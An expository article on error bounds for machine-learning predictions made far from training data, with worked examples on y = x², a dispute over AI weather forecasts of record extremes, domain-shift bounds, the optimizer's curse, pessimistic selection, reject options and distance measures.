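# Conservative error bounds for machine-learning predictions made far from training data

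## Why a good test score says little about error far from the data

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the formula's outputs are close to those in a set of known examples. The tuned model returns an output for any input, including inputs unlike every example. Extrapolation is prediction at an input that is not surrounded by the examples and is far from them by some stated measure of distance. Materials scientists extrapolate when they simulate a crystal defect with a model fitted to other arrangements of atoms, and weather services do so when the atmosphere enters a state unlike any in their records.

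An error bound is a stated upper limit on the absolute difference between a prediction and the true value. It can be a single number or a function of the input. A conservative bound errs on the side of being too wide, so the true error seldom or never exceeds it. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the interval the bound sets around the prediction, and sharpness is how narrow that interval is. An enormous interval gives full coverage, but it is hard to get full coverage with an interval narrow enough to be useful.

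### What a test score measures

The training data are known pairs of an input and its output. Statistical theory treats them as random draws from a training distribution, which determines which inputs appear and how often. Fitting a model means choosing parameters that make an average penalty, usually the squared difference between prediction and truth, small on the training data. Because a flexible model can memorise its examples, practitioners hold some back from fitting and compute the average penalty on those, which is called the test error.

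The held-back examples come from the same source as the rest, so the test error is a good estimate of the average error on further inputs from that source. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) states the condition formally. The usual guarantees about the expected penalty under a test distribution require that distribution to be identical to the training distribution, which produced the data. An input that the training distribution never produces contributes nothing to the average error, so the model could be wrong there by any amount without changing the test error.

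### Three points and a straight line

A very small dataset shows the effect. Suppose y = x² is observed without noise at x = 0, 1 and 2, where its values are 0, 1 and 4. Someone who does not know the rule fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors at the three points, and gets y = −1/3 + 2x.

| x | Truth | Line | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
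| 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.67 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 25 | 9.67 | 15.33 |
| 10 | 100 | 19.67 | 80.33 |

The truth minus the line equals (x − 1)² − 2/3. This difference stays within 2/3 of zero for x between 0 and 2. Outside that range, it grows with the square of the distance from x = 1.

A large test set from the training interval would not reveal how large the error is outside it. With a million test inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2, the root-mean-square error is about 0.45, while the error at x = 3 is seven times that and the error at x = 10 about 180 times. More training data from the same interval would not help either. A line fitted to an unlimited number of points spread evenly between 0 and 2 is y = −2/3 + 2x. Its test error is a third lower, at 0.30, but its error at x = 3 is slightly higher, at 3.67.

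Weather forecasting offers a real but disputed example. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all land data for 2020, the AI models mostly had lower error. But in the cases that broke a local record from the training period, including 162,751 heat records, HRES had lower error for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors in these cases grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken.

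Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute the conclusion that AI models cannot extrapolate. The three models give a single forecast, and a model that minimises squared error predicts the average of the possible futures, which is less extreme than some of those futures. Among cases selected because the outcome was extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average therefore falls short of the outcome, and the gap grows as the outcomes become more extreme. They tested four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, and these beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records in 2022 at almost every lead time, though for wind the advantage shrank on more extreme records. They also found that changing only the dataset used as the truth can reverse the rankings for 2020. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the selection problem and repeated the comparison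 on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record. HRES still came out ahead. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also favours the newer systems on heat but does not rule out limits to their extrapolation.

A local record is also an unusual output, but the input that led to it may not be unusual. GraphCast forecast the unprecedented 2024 rainfall in Dubai well, possibly because similar dynamics had produced extremes in other regions, as Zhang and colleagues mention. Whichever side is right about the cause, AI models of both generations tend to have better overall scores, and only scoring the records separately showed where that lead held.

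### Three sources of error

Prediction error has three sources, and they respond differently to more data.

Noise is variation in the outputs that the inputs do not explain, such as the scatter of repeated measurements. The resulting uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more data cannot remove it. The three-point dataset has no noise, but if each reading were off by up to 0.1, the parabola through them could miss by 0.7 at x = 3 and by 16 at x = 10.

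The second source is too little data, which lets several parameter settings fit all the observations. Without the point at x = 2, every parabola of the form x² + c·x(x − 1) passes through the two remaining points. At x = 3 these parabolas equal 9 + 6c, which can be any number. The third observation fixes c at zero, so the prediction is 9.

The third source is misspecification, which means that no single setting of the parameters reproduces all the data. For example, no straight line passes through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). With unlimited data from y = x² between 0 and 2, the slope and intercept of the best line are known exactly, but the line still misses the curve by 3.67 at x = 3. The usual Bayesian calculation expresses uncertainty as a spread of plausible parameter values. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) shows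 that this spread shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, however badly the model fits, so it does not account for the error that remains.

In some fields, such as the modeling of interatomic potentials, most of the error comes from this third source, misspecification. Interatomic potentials are fast formulas used in place of quantum-mechanical calculations of the energy of a group of atoms. Those calculations give practically the same answer every time, so there is almost no noise. Data are also plentiful. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) fitted theirs to 7,000 energies and 122,853 force components. They also cite earlier findings that such potentials can produce unstable simulations even when their average errors are very low.

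Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, classify too little data, misspecification, random variation between training runs, and domain shift as epistemic uncertainty, the kind that better knowledge could reduce. Domain shift is a change between the conditions of training and those of use. They warn that most methods for computing error bars are calibrated only when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

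### Why the data alone give no bound

Suppose there is no noise or misspecification, so the observations are exact and the model reproduces every one of them. There is still no bound on the error at x = 3. The function c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) equals zero at x = 0, 1 and 2, so adding it to x² gives a function that matches all three observations for every value of c. At x = 3 that function equals 9 + 6c. The truth there would be 15 with c = 1, 0 with c = −1.5, and 6,009 with c = 1,000. For any proposed finite bound, some value of c fits the data perfectly but gives an error that exceeds the bound.

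A fourth observation at x = 1.5 would rule out this particular function, but multiplying by (x − 1.5) gives another that fits all four observations. Even knowing the truth everywhere from 0 to 2 would not limit the error outside that range. McCormick (2026) proves this in general in *Position*, a paper on scientific discovery with machine learning. The proof uses a bump function, a smooth function that equals zero outside a small region. Adding a bump located away from the data to the truth gives a function that still matches the truth at every data point but, because the bump can be scaled to any height, can differ from it by any amount elsewhere. McCormick also proves that if two candidate explanations agree on everything observable in one regime but differ on the question asked, any procedure for choosing between them is wrong at least half the time under one of the two, whatever the sample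 size.

The size of the unavoidable error depends on how large the hidden part may be. *Stable but Hidden* (2026) contains a result that covers the example here. If the modeller knows that the truth is x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), and knows the size of c but not its sign, then the truth at x = 3 could be either 9 + 6|c| or 9 − 6|c|. The best guess is 9, which has an error of 6|c| in both cases, because any other guess has a larger error in one of them. No other estimator and no further data from x = 0, 1 and 2 can lower this worst-case error.

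One might object that nobody seriously expects a hidden bump at x = 3. Less contrived rivals exist, though. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, pair x² with the exponential 4^(x−1). The two agree exactly at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by only 0.25 halfway between. At x = 3 they give 9 and 16, and at x = 10 they give 100 and 262,144. (The observation at x = 0 would separate them, since the exponential equals 0.25 there.)

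The same team trained two identical neural networks on the sine function between −π and π, one with x as its input and the other with sin x and cos x. Both had errors of about 0.3 percent inside this training window. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 156 percent, while the second's was still 0.3 percent. The score inside the window therefore did not show which network would extrapolate. Cross-validation, which repeatedly refits a model with part of the training data held out, was not reliable either. In 300 trials with four candidate representations, it picked the correct one 81 percent of the time and otherwise picked polynomials that imitate a sine inside the window. This case is milder than the bump, because enough precise data inside the window would eventually distinguish a sine from a polynomial.

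McCormick found something similar in a simulation with 22 models of three common types, all fitted to the same data. Their mean squared test errors were between about 0.003 and 0.005. One input almost duplicated another in the training data, and when McCormick varied only that input, the models' predictions diverged markedly.

### What has to be assumed

Every bound on extrapolation error therefore rests on an assumption about the true function, and that assumption must include a number or a definite form. For example, if the true function is x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) and we assume that c is at most 0.1 in size, its value at x = 3 lies between 8.4 and 9.6. Assuming only that the function is smooth gives no bound, because this formula is a smooth polynomial for any c, even 1,000.

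Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort assumptions into those about the formula, those about general properties such as smoothness or periodicity, and those about the mechanism behind the data. Different assumptions lead to different methods. If we assume a limit on how fast the true function can change per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant), we can calculate a worst-case envelope, which gives the lowest and highest values the function could take at each input. Pfister and Bühlmann derive their own bounds by assuming that a chosen derivative is no more extreme outside the data than inside. If the formula is known but its parameters are not, the data limit the possible parameter values, which in turn limit the prediction. Extreme value theory, which Engelke and colleagues review, assumes that the tails of a distribution behave regularly,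 so that moderately large observations provide information about larger ones. Conformal prediction can set the width of an interval from the errors on held-back cases if shuffling the old and new cases together would make no difference. People who use ensembles, groups of models fitted to the same task with some variation, hope that the models disagree where they are wrong. For misspecified models, Swinburne and Perez spread the parameters widely enough that some setting matches each training point, and their method relies on the same spread to cover new points.

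Data can refute some of these assumptions. The rise from 1 to 4 between x = 1 and x = 2 rules out any Lipschitz constant below 3. But observations between 0 and 2 can't confirm that the same constant holds at x = 3.

An early example from nuclear physics shows that a low test error does not guarantee accurate predictions, or reliable error bars, outside the training range. In *Extrapolating from neural network models*, Pastore and Carnini (2020) trained a small network on y = x² with 100 points between 0 and 1. Its mean squared error was about 0.00005 on the training points and very similar on the held-back points. Beyond x = 1, the network's predictions continued in a straight line while the true curve grew steeper. Pastore and Carnini computed error bars in two ways, by retraining the network 100 times on random subsets of the data (the bootstrap) and by switching off a random neuron at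 each prediction (dropout). Each bar spanned 68 percent of the predictions, and both kinds contained the true curve only up to about x = 1.25.

Pastore and Carnini then turned to the binding energies of atomic nuclei. They generated the energies from two established nuclear models so that they would know the right answers, trained networks on the nuclei that experiments have measured, and tested them on heavier isotopes of calcium and lead. Error bars from averaging over successive stages of one training run stopped containing the true values soon after the last training isotope. Dropout error bars contained them for only a few isotopes under one nuclear model and did better under the other, perhaps by accident. Bootstrap error bars contained the true values throughout, but they soon reached several hundred kiloelectronvolts per particle, against a validation error of about 100, and Pastore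 and Carnini judged them too wide for the prediction to be meaningful. They describe all three kinds of error bar as lower bounds on the extrapolation error, whereas a conservative bound has to be an upper bound.

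## Choosing which error to bound: average, high-probability or worst-case

A bound can limit a model's average error over many inputs, its error on all but a small share of them, or its largest error anywhere in a stated region. A model can do well by one of these measures and badly by another, so a modeller must choose one before calculating a bound.

### Three targets

Let f(x) be the true value at input x, g(x) the prediction, and e(x) = |f(x) − g(x)| the absolute error. Let P be the distribution of future inputs, and let X be a specified set of inputs.

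- The average error is the mean of e(x) when x comes from P. The root-mean-square error, the square root of the mean of e(x)², is a version that gives large errors more weight.
- A high-probability bound is a number b such that e(x) ≤ b with probability at least 1 − δ when x comes from P. A 95 percent bound has δ = 0.05.
- A worst-case bound is a number b such that e(x) ≤ b for every x in X.

Take the least-squares line, −1/3 + 2x, from the three-point dataset. Suppose that 99 in every 100 future inputs fall evenly between 0 and 2 and the other one is x = 3. The root-mean-square error is then 0.56, the smallest 95 percent bound is about 0.67, and the smallest worst-case bound is 3.33. (Calculating these figures takes the true value at x = 3, which a modeller would not have.)

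An average limits how common large errors can be. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one input in k² can have an error at least k times the root-mean-square error. The error at x = 3 is six times the root-mean-square error, so errors at least that large can affect at most one input in 36. But we can't use the inequality to tell whether a particular input is one of them.

The 95 percent bound has a similar weakness. It holds for 95 draws in 100, but the failures can all fall on the same kind of input. Here it fails every time the input is 3, and a user who knows that the input is 3 has no reason to expect 95 percent reliability. Conformal prediction, in its basic form, gives a guarantee of this kind. (Some high-probability bounds attach the probability to the training data instead: in 95 of 100 repetitions of the data collection, the bound would hold for every input on a fixed list. That is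 a stronger promise about any one input, and it matters below.)

Only the worst-case bound is guaranteed to hold for any particular input in X. It is wide because it has to cover the largest error anywhere in X. Between 0 and 2 the line is never off by more than 0.67, but a worst-case bound that also covers x = 3 has to be five times as large. A bound that varies with the input, b(x), avoids some of this excess width.

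### Minimising the worst error on the data

Fitting a model to keep its largest training error small does not necessarily make it safer far from the data, as the running dataset shows. A minimax fit minimises the largest absolute error at the three points instead of the squared errors, and gives the line −1/2 + 2x.

| | Least squares | Minimax |
|---|---|---|
| Line | −1/3 + 2x | −1/2 + 2x |
| Root-mean-square error on the data | 0.47 | 0.50 |
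| Largest error on the data | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Error at x = 3 | 3.33 | 3.50 |

No line can have a largest error below 0.5. A line's value at x = 1 is always the mean of its values at x = 0 and x = 2. The true values at those two points are 0 and 4, with a mean of 2, but the true value at x = 1 is 1. Because of this mismatch of 1, no line fits all three points, and the largest error is smallest when the line is half a unit too high at x = 1 and half a unit too low at both ends.

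The truth minus the minimax line is (x − 1)² − 1/2, so the line's error also stays within 0.5 everywhere between 0 and 2, but it exceeds 0.5 past x = 2. The two lines have the same slope, and the minimax line is one sixth lower. The true curve rises above both, so the minimax line's error is one sixth larger at every input beyond 2. If the truth had flattened out instead, the lower line might have been closer. Neither fit is safer in general, because the minimax fit minimises the maximum error only over the data points.

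### A bound on the average error after a shift

If the inputs in use come from a different distribution than the training inputs, can we still bound the average error? The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their theorem covers classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, and the error is the share of inputs that receive the wrong label. They call the training conditions the source and the conditions of use the target. For every classifier h in a chosen class,

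target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The source error is the familiar one, which a test set from the source can estimate.

The divergence d is based on how much the disagreement rate between two classifiers differs between source and target inputs. The largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, is ½d. Estimating d requires only unlabelled inputs. A practical approximation is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it succeeds, the larger the divergence. With finite samples, the theorem has an additional term for sampling error, which can be large. For a linear classifier with ten features and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, this term is about 0.6 at 95 percent confidence, while the maximum possible error rate is 1.

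The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint model, the single classifier in the class for which that sum is lowest. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both the source and the target, so good performance on the source is no evidence of good performance on the target.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. On target inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. The rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most ½d. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target.

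For example, suppose source inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, target inputs are uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 2.5, and every classifier in the class answers "yes" above some threshold. Two such classifiers disagree on the interval between their thresholds, so ½d is 0.25, the share of target inputs above 2, where there are no source inputs. If the correct answer is "yes" above 1 and the trained threshold is 1.04, the source error is 0.02 and λ is zero. The bound on the target error is therefore 0.27, while the true target error is 0.02.

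Now suppose that the correct answer goes back to "no" above 2. The training data and the unlabelled target inputs are unchanged, but λ is now 0.25, the bound is 0.52 and the true target error is 0.27. Only labels for inputs above 2 could reveal the change. Estimating λ takes labelled target data, because λ includes a target error, and anyone with enough of that data can measure the target error of h directly. In practice people assume that λ is small. Like the limit on c in the previous section, this assumption is necessary because the observable terms alone don't bound the target error.

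The theorem also gives no useful information about a single input, because every term in it is an average or a difference of averages. Even if the target distribution consists of the single input x = 3, the classifiers with thresholds 2 and 4 agree on every source input and disagree at 3, so ½d equals 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100 percent.

### Searching for the worst error

A worst-case bound is much easier to get if the modeller can look up the true value at any input. Suppose we can do this for y = x² anywhere between 0 and 3, and we still want to fit a straight line. We start with the minimax line −1/2 + 2x and search the whole interval for its largest error, which is 3.5 at x = 3. Adding the true value there to the data and refitting gives −1 + 3x, whose largest error on the four points is 1. When we search the interval again, we find a larger error of 1.25 at x = 1.5.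 Adding that point and refitting gives −1.125 + 3x. Its largest error is 1.125, both on the data and over the whole interval, and no straight line can do better between 0 and 3.

*Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (Bemporad, 2026) develops this procedure for neural networks and other flexible models. Each round fits the model by minimising a smooth approximation to the largest error on the current samples, because the true maximum has sharp corners that standard fitting methods handle poorly. A global search then looks for the input in the domain where the model's error is largest, and the procedure adds that input to the samples. The worst error can rise between rounds, so the procedure keeps the model with the smallest worst error so far.

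A single worst-case bound is too conservative, so Bemporad adds a bound that varies with the input. A second network learns a positive function ε(x) that is as small as possible while staying at or above the absolute error at every sample. Between samples, ε(x) may still be smaller than the error. Bemporad therefore runs another global search to find the largest ratio of error to ε(x) over the domain, and multiplies ε(x) by that ratio. The final bound at each input is the smaller of this scaled function and the constant bound.

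The most informative experiment uses a network to approximate a model predictive controller, which computes each control input by solving an optimisation problem and can be too slow on small hardware. Bemporad's network had four inputs and was trained on 1,000 initial samples and 1,000 selected by the search. Its largest error was 0.065. The same network trained on 100,000 random samples had a largest error of 0.399 with the usual squared-error loss and 0.398 with the worst-case loss. An error of 0.4 is serious in a system where the control input may change by at most 0.5 per step. Without the search, changing the loss made almost no difference, as with the two straight lines. The process took about 37 minutes with the search and just over one minute without it.

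In a smaller test, on a pendulum with friction, the method bounded the error of a prediction a tenth of a second ahead at 0.081 radians for the angle and 2.64 radians per second for the velocity, or 2.8 and 5.7 percent of their largest values. Another test approximated an irregular set of allowed points by a simpler convex one. After fitting, Bemporad searched for the forbidden point that the simple model scored as most acceptable, and tightened the acceptance threshold enough to exclude it. The resulting model accepts no forbidden points, though it rejects some allowed ones, so it is conservative in the sense used here.

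These guarantees hold only if the global search finds the largest error. Bemporad proves that a long enough search comes within any chosen tolerance of that error if both functions have a finite Lipschitz constant. However, the required search can be very long, and the experiments capped each search at 2,000 evaluations. The search quickly gets harder as the number of inputs grows. The bound also doesn't apply outside the stated domain.

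The larger restriction is that the method needs the true value at each input the search picks. That is realistic when the true values come from a slow computer program, as with the controller. It is partly realistic for interatomic potentials, since researchers can run a quantum-mechanical calculation on any arrangement of atoms but cannot search all the arrangements. It is impossible for next year's weather. Where the method does work, it removes the extrapolation instead of bounding its error, because the search collects data at the inputs that were far from the training data.

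### Which target suits which use

When many predictions are made and each has low stakes, the average error is usually the right one to bound. If a retailer forecasts demand for thousands of products, its losses depend on the total of its errors, and one bad forecast hardly matters. The main danger is a shift in the data's distribution.

For a single high-stakes decision, a low average error over other cases is little help. An engineer who has to approve one component under a load outside the tested range needs a bound on the error for that component. The bound can be worst-case, or it can hold with high probability if that probability comes from an assumption about this component rather than from the fraction of other cases in which the bound holds.

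The hardest case is an input chosen by an optimiser. Suppose a laboratory uses a model to score 1,000 candidate materials and makes the one with the highest score. The model's errors then influence which candidate is chosen. If each score has a 95 percent upper limit on its overstatement, about 50 of the 1,000 limits fail, and they fail for the candidates whose scores are most inflated. The laboratory needs limits that hold for all the candidates at once. If the errors are independent and normal, a 95 percent chance that every limit holds requires a margin of about 3.9 standard deviations on each score, compared with 1.6 for a single candidate chosen in advance.

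### What selection does to an unbiased estimate

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the underlying effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose the options are all equally good, and each estimate equals the true value plus an independent normal error with mean zero. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest estimate has the highest error, so it is too high on average. The table gives the average overstatement in standard deviations of the error.

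| Number of options | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The figures for 3 and 10 come from Smith and Winkler and are reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The figure for 100 is from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The last figure uses a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), in which the expected maximum of n draws is close to (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The expected maximum grows slowly with n, and for a million options the formula gives about 4.9.

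The effect does not depend on normally distributed errors or equally good options. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is at most the best option's true value. The winner's overstatement is therefore at least as large as the best option's. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overstatement averages zero, so the winner's averages at least zero.

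For normal errors of equal size, the overstatement is largest when the options are equally good, because real differences make it more likely that the best option has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, give figures for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The overstatement is 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the overstatement falls to 0.21. The original paper gave these overstatements as 0.22 and 0.05, which greatly understated the problem. Errors shared by all the options also matter less, since an error that raises every estimate equally does not change which one is highest.

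Errors tend to be larger far from the training data than near it. Suppose nine familiar options have estimates with a standard deviation of 0.1, one unfamiliar option has a standard deviation of 3, and all ten are truly worth zero. The unfamiliar option has the highest estimate about 48 percent of the time, and when it does, that estimate is too high by about 2.5 on average. An optimiser that picks the highest estimate is therefore biased towards inputs where the model is least reliable. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure for options with few samples.

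As one remedy, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior distribution for the true values. Noisy estimates then shrink towards the prior mean, and the option with the highest adjusted value is no longer overstated on average. Ben-Haim raises a practical objection by asking where the prior comes from. Far from the data, this is much the same question as which assumption to make about the truth.

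### Choosing by the lower bound

The pessimistic rule uses a lower bound on each option's value instead of a prior, and chooses the option whose bound is highest. In the example with ten options, if the lower bound is the estimate minus two standard deviations, the unfamiliar option is chosen about 2 percent of the time instead of 48 percent.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a short proof of what the rule guarantees. Write V for true value and L for lower bound, and suppose that L ≤ V for every option. Let a be the option that the rule chooses and a* the best one. Then V(a) ≥ L(a), because L is a lower bound, and L(a) ≥ L(a*), because a has the highest lower bound. So

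V(a*) − V(a) ≤ V(a*) − L(a*).

The loss from choosing wrongly is at most the gap between the value of the best option, a*, and its lower bound. This guarantee holds however badly the model estimates the other options, as long as their lower bounds are valid. The same argument works with any other option in place of a*, so even if a* is unfamiliar, the rule does nearly as well as the best option that the data cover well. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends the result from average reward to measures that also account for risk.

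The choice can depend on how pessimism is applied. Suppose two models both fit the data. In the first, option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0. In the second, A is worth 0.97 and B is worth 0.99. The rule above compares each option's lowest value, 0.97 for A and 0 for B, and chooses A. Another procedure adopts the model whose best option is worth less, here the second, and chooses that option, B. But B is worth 0 if the first model is right. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) analyses a conflict of this kind and favours giving up a negligible amount under one model to avoid a catastrophic error under the other.

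The rule can miss a better option, as the running dataset shows. Suppose higher y is better and the choice is between x = 2, where y is known to be 4, and x = 3. Under the earlier assumption that the truth is x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) with c at most 0.1 in size, the lower bound at x = 3 is 8.4, so the rule selects x = 3. If the modeller assumes only that c is at most 1 in size, the lower bound drops to 3, and the rule selects x = 2. The true value at x = 3 is 9, so the weaker assumption leads to a y that is 5 units lower. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a policy as avoiding uninformative regions "even if the true value in those regions might be high".

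Researchers have measured this drawback most directly in offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed log of past actions and their results to train a program to choose actions. The program cannot try anything new during training. Most methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty, often estimated from the disagreement of an ensemble. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without the penalty. Their simplest test has two options, and the log contains only one of them, which gives an average reward of 0.5. With a large enough penalty, the program never tries the other option, even when its reward is far higher. Without the penalty, the program briefly tries the unknown option once it is in use and then keeps whichever is better. It does slightly worse than the penalized program when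 the unknown option is bad and much better when it is good.

On 12 standard simulated locomotion tasks, Ni and colleagues' method averaged 80.1 points without a penalty. Small penalties left the score almost unchanged, but a penalty of 1.0 lowered it to 73.1 and a penalty of 5.0 lowered it to 57.4. These results don't show that pessimism is unhelpful, since the best conservative method averaged 83.6 on the same tasks, and adding a penalty to Ni and colleagues' method raised its score on one dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. Their method was weakest when the logged data was narrow, and ranked among the best on only 3 of 15 such datasets. Even without a penalty, it is cautious in one respect, because it cuts off simulated futures once the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold.

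Much of the advantage in the two-option test comes from being able to try the unknown option and go back. Someone who must commit once to a bridge or a drug dose cannot do this, so the drawbacks of pessimism are easier to justify.

### Declining to answer

Sometimes the bound is too wide to base a decision on. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues that high-stakes engineering systems then need a reject option, a way to withhold the prediction. There is also a theoretical reason for this option. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee that must hold under an arbitrary change of distribution has to either assume some structure or decline to answer for some inputs.

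A proposal for "conservative classifiers" shows how declining to answer can turn a bound on average loss into protection against distribution shift. Suppose we know only that a classifier's mean loss is at most 1 on the training distribution. In the worst case, all the loss falls on a single input x. If x has probability p(x) in training, the loss there can be as high as 1/p(x), and if x has probability q(x) in use, always answering could give an average loss of q(x)/p(x). To keep the expected loss from its answers within a limit d, the system answers with probability d·p(x)/q(x), or always if that number exceeds 1, and hands the remaining cases to a person. With d = 2, it answers only 4 percent of the time on an input that is 50 times as common in use as in training. It never answers on an input that does not occur in training, such as x = 3 in the running example.

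The more common method is to decline to predict when the model's confidence is low. This works less well under a shift, because the confidence can be wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers that could abstain, using artificial data, images with increasing corruption, and cancer scans from a hospital system that was not in the training data. As the shift grew, the classifiers' ranking of easy and hard cases fell further short of the ideal, and they gave wrong answers with high confidence on inputs they should have declined.

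Comparing probabilities doesn't rely on the model's confidence, but it needs good estimates of p and q, which are hard to get when each input has many features. It can also reject too many inputs. If every input includes a date, for example, all new inputs have dates that never occurred in training and the system rejects nearly all of them, so someone has to decide which differences between inputs matter.

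## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

A modeller decides which differences between inputs matter by choosing a measure of distance from the training data. Turning this distance into an error bound requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast the true output can change as the input changes. If the measure gives a small distance for an input unlike the training data, any bound based on it will be too narrow there, so it helps to know how each measure fails.

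The table gives four common measures for the running dataset, next to the error of the least-squares line.

| | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training point | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Leverage | 0.83 | 2.33 | 40.83 |
| D-optimality grade | 1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Error of the line | 0.33 | 3.33 | 80.33 |

Here all four rise with the error. They come apart when the inputs have many features or the training data fall into separate groups.

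### Why the convex hull is a poor test

The simplest test for extrapolation is whether the input lies outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. For the running dataset, the hull is the interval from 0 to 2, so the test correctly classifies x = 3 as extrapolation.

When there are many features, almost every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with 1,000 independent features. For any one feature, a new value falls between the smallest and largest training values with probability 999/1,001, or 99.8 percent. The chance that this happens for all 1,000 features is about 14 percent. The hull lies inside the box that these ranges define, so at least 86 percent of new inputs fall outside the hull, even though they come from the same distribution as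 the training data.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the training points unless there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100. They also tested images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, describing each by randomly chosen features from a pretrained network. With 10 features, 90 percent of the test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 features the share was 26 percent, and with 30 it was 1 percent. Networks classify such test images well, so being outside the hull is a poor indicator of the error.

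*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the hull becomes useless once features outnumber observations, because it is then flat and has no volume to contain a new point. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes an enlarged hull for cases where the plain one is too conservative, but how far to enlarge it is again a question about distance. The hull can also be too generous, as when the training inputs form a ring and the hull includes the empty middle.

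### Distance from the nearest point or from the centre

The distance to the nearest training point is the smallest value of ‖x − xᵢ‖ over all training inputs xᵢ. It is correctly large in the middle of a wide ring of training points or in a wide gap between them, but it depends on the units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies differences in that feature by a thousand. Rescaling every feature to the same spread removes the dependence on units but still gives irrelevant features the same weight as important ones.

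Two points at equal distance from the training data can have very different errors. Savvides, Luu and Puolamäki (2024), in *Error bounds for any regression model using Gaussian processes with gradient information*, illustrate this with a function that varies faster along one input variable than along the other, so a fitted model's error rises faster in the steep direction. They replace the plain distance between a point x and a training point xᵢ with √((x − xᵢ)ᵀC(x − xᵢ)), where the matrix C gives the average squared slope of the function in each direction. The modeller can set C from expert knowledge or from slopes estimated on the training data, but the second option assumes that the steep directions stay the same outside the data.

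The Mahalanobis distance measures from the centre of the data instead:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the spread of each feature and the correlations between features. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean by the ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 4.5, because the two features rarely move in opposite directions.

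The formula suits data that form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. It becomes unstable if the data barely vary in some direction, because a trivial deviation in that direction counts as a huge distance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) addresses this instability by rescaling the inputs to the formula and adding a small constant to the covariance.

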